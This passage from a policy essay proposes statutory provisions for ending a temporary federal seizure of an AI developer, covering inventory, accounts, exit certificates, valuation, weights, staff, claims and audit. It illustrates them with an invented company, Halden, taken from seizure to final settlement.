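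The June episode gives some reason for doubt. The Center for American Progress warned that a President with secret power over releases could give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other party's. Permanent ownership would give every future President more power of that kind. It would also leave rivals and foreign developers free to build the same thing, unless the government controlled them too.

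Some critics oppose any takeover. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, doubt that a company could freely choose whether to sell shares to the government, because the government also controls its federal contracts, antitrust cases and permits. They fear that a government owner would influence what a model may tell its users. They also think it is too early to pick winners, and compare AI in 2026 to the internet in 1996. These are good arguments against buying stakes in healthy companies, but weaker ones against a temporary seizure in an emergency, when the alternative might be to leave a dangerous model with a company that has lost control of it.

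Huddleston and DeHaven also cite their colleague Ilya Somin, who argues that taking half of a company's stock without payment would violate the Fifth Amendment even if Congress called it a tax. If courts agreed, the Treasury would have to give up the shares or owe about as much as the fund's whole $7 trillion. Even Sanders's supporters therefore need an exit clause. The simplest would cancel the government's new shares, restoring the old owners' percentages, and state that past votes and dividends remain valid.

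Supporters of permanent ownership could probably accept a return to private hands if a safety law already covered every developer, the public kept a nonvoting stake, and the government could still restrict a particular dangerous model. Critics could more easily accept a seizure with a fixed end, full payment, access to the courts and a ban on instructions about a model's opinions. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that DeHaven also wants the government to unwind the stakes it already holds. A permanent public stake would therefore be hard for him to accept, even without votes.

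The two sides have less reason to fight over records, accounts and appraisals, since a permanent owner also needs to know what it owns and has spent. The main conflict is over what happens if Congress does nothing. The draft below lets federal control lapse, because a majority that wants to keep a company can pass a law to do so. Someone who thinks an early return could be catastrophic would reasonably have control continue by default.

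### Matching the exit to the takeover

| What the government took | Way out | What the statute must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Possession of a solvent developer | Handback to the same owners | Rent, damage and payment for models built with public money |
| All the shares, by purchase | Public offering, then more sales | Who votes the unsold shares |
| A large shareholding after a rescue | Sell-down | How loans and preferred stock become ordinary shares |
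| New shares collected as a tax | Buyback and cancellation, or sell-down | The price and who approves it |
| A failed developer turned into a public laboratory | Transfer to a new company, then a public offering | Which staff, models and computing the new company gets |
| Power over releases and customers | Withdrawal of the order | An end date and limits on new orders |

A statute that returns the company to its owners by default still needs another exit in case they go bankrupt or become unacceptable during federal control. It could require a public offering to begin within six months if a court finds that the owners cannot take the company back. Without that clause, officials would have no power to sell a company they could not return.

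A company that bought back 5 percent of its original share count each year would need ten years to retire a government's half. The share price would change over that time, so the statute should set a method for calculating the buyback price rather than a fixed amount. Sanders's bill already requires a yearly valuation of shares that have no market price, to calculate the public's dividend. The same valuation could set the buyback price.

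### The provisions in order

The ten provisions below assume that the government takes possession of a solvent developer and later returns it to its owners. If the government sold the developer instead, the valuation panel would set a minimum price rather than measure damage, and most of the other provisions would stay the same.

#### 1. Inventory at seizure

Within thirty days, a court-appointed inspector lists the company's models, data, contracts, staff and computing capacity. For each set of weights, the inspector records a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents. The code changes if anyone alters the file. A register tracks every copy of the weights and who holds it. The inspector also records the average share price over the six months before the first public report of a seizure, so that rumors do not reduce what the owners receive.

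#### 2. Separate accounts

The company keeps its own books during federal control, and agencies pay the market price for any computing or models they use. Before each training run, the government and an owners' representative sign a record of who is paying for the run and what older property it uses.

The managers now work under the government, so the owners need their own representative. Without one, the owners could be unable to sue, as AIG's shareholders were. The board from before the seizure could continue as an owners' committee, with a budget for lawyers and appraisers but no power over the business.

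#### 3. Exit condition

The clause could read as follows, with the date set eight months after the seizure:

> Federal control of the company ends at 12:01 a.m. on November 1, 2028. The Secretary may extend control up to twice, by six months each time, by publishing a certificate at least 90 days before control would otherwise end. The certificate must name the danger that remains, describe the tests that show it, and explain why an order covering only the model would not be enough.

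A court may give the Secretary one ten-day period to correct a defective certificate. This prevents a clerical mistake from releasing a dangerous company, and the 90 days leave time for the correction. Secret test results can go to the judge and to lawyers with security clearance.

A further sentence should stop officials from continuing control by letter:

> After that day, no officer of the United States may direct the company's releases, staff or customers, except under a published order that applies equally to every developer with a similar model.

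#### 4. Notice

If no certificate appears by the deadline, the government announces the return to the company, its staff, its customers and its suppliers. Control ends at the deadline even if officials forget to announce it. For one year, suppliers cannot cancel a contract merely because the company has changed hands. Bankruptcy law already restricts clauses that cancel a contract because one side has gone bankrupt. Customers also need notice, which they did not get in June 2026. Spencer Fane observed that the 18-day shutdown was too long for ordinary outage credits and too short to trigger most rights to end a contract.

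#### 5. Valuation panel

The owners' committee and the Treasury choose three appraisers under the rules written for the Treasury's bank warrants, including the rule for excluding an extreme figure. The panel starts work on the day of the notice and reports before the return. It must also determine how much each cause contributed to any change in value. No appraiser may have worked for the company, a competitor or the controlling agency in the previous two years.

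#### 6. Weights and security

On the day of the return, the company receives every model on the register, and the government deletes all copies that the statute does not allow it to keep. The inspector checks agencies and contractors, and a named court can order deletion and impose daily penalties.

The model weights also need guarding while the company rebuilds its own security team. The government could keep its guards and monitoring in place for up to 90 days, at public expense and under the company's direction. The statute should assign liability for a theft in that period, or each side will blame the other.

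#### 7. Staff

Employees keep their pay, and their shares continue to vest during federal control. In a temporary takeover, the pay scale that Schneier and Sanders propose would encourage researchers to leave before the owners got the company back, though it may suit a permanent laboratory. A retention payment helps if part of it is paid after the company is returned. Foreign employees may keep working unless the government makes a finding about a particular person. Lutnick's order of June 12 shut out Anthropic's foreign staff for two weeks, until he exempted them for Mythos 5. Officials who ran the company may not work for it or a competitor for two years.

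#### 8. Settlement of claims

The government pays rent monthly while it controls the company. Within a month of returning it, the government pays the undisputed part of the remaining bill, and the Court of Federal Claims decides the rest, with interest. The owners' committee can sue in the company's name. Congress also has to decide whether customers who lost service can claim compensation. Paying all of them could cost more than the rent, but refunding fees they had paid in advance would be cheap and fair.

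#### 9. Residual rights

A schedule lists each right the government keeps, with its purpose, end date, waiver rule and court. Any right not on the schedule ends when federal control ends. Side promises like those Anthropic made in June 2026 have no force unless the government publishes them in the schedule.

#### 10. Audit

The Government Accountability Office gets access to both sides' books on the first day and reports every six months, rather than only afterward as with Conrail. The accounts close two years after the company returns to private hands, except for claims already in court.

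### Halden from seizure to final settlement

Halden, the invented developer worth $1 trillion before its seizure, was under federal control for 14 months. The dates below apply the ten provisions to it:

| Date | Stage | What goes wrong | What the statute provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2028 | Inventory | Managers leave a half-trained model off the list | It counts as built with public money unless the owners prove otherwise |
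| June 15, 2028 | Separate accounts | An agency charges Halden for $2 billion of the agency's own computing | The agency repays Halden |
| August 3, 2028 | Exit condition | The certificate omits why an order on one model would not be enough | The Secretary has ten days to correct it |
| January 31, 2029 | Notice | A cloud supplier plans to cancel its contract on the day of return | The supplier must wait a year |
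| April 2, 2029 | Valuation | The owners' appraiser gives an extremely low figure | The panel excludes it |
| May 1, 2029 | Weights | The inspector finds an unregistered copy at a contractor | The court orders deletion and daily penalties |
| May 2, 2029 | Staff | A third of the senior researchers have offers from rivals | Half of their retention pay comes due only on November 1 |
| June 1, 2029 | Claims | The Treasury disputes $30 billion of the damage | It pays the rest, and a court decides the dispute |
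| November 1, 2030 | Residual rights | The Navy has not replaced a system that uses a Halden model | A board allows six more months at the market price |
| May 1, 2031 | Audit | Auditors find that the Treasury paid a $400 million power bill twice | Halden repays it, and the accounts close |

In August 2028 the Secretary certifies that Halden's best model can find serious flaws in the software that runs power grids. The owners' committee shows a judge that the certificate does not explain why restricting that model would not be enough. Within the ten days allowed, the Secretary adds that thieves have broken into Halden's network twice and that the company cannot yet protect the model's weights. Control continues until May 1, 2029, without the judge having to decide whether the model is safe. By January the network is secure and rivals sell models with the same abilities, so the Secretary does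 not renew.

The owners' appraiser values Halden at $640 billion, the Treasury's at $840 billion, and the third at $800 billion. The owners gain from a low figure because it makes the damage look larger. Their appraiser's figure is $160 billion below the middle one, while the Treasury's is $40 billion above it. Because the low figure is more than twice as far from the middle as the high one, the panel drops it and averages the other two to get $820 billion. The panel attributes $80 billion of the lost value to government orders.

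The Treasury has already paid the rent, at $5 billion a month. It still owes $80 billion for damage, minus the $30 billion cost of the new model. But it accepts only $50 billion of the damage, so it subtracts the $30 billion and pays $20 billion on June 1, 2029. A year later the court awards the other $30 billion for damage, plus $1.5 billion of interest at 5 percent. Halden gets most of its money within a month of the return, while many railroads in 1920 waited for theirs through a cash shortage.

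The clauses on weights and staff are the least reliable. The inspector can confirm that the contractor deleted the copy on its computers, but cannot prove that no employee made another. If such a copy reaches a competitor, the owners will have to sue for damages and show where the copy came from. The retention payment keeps most of the researchers until November, when they are free to leave. This gives Halden six months to make them a better offer, and a statute can do little more than that.
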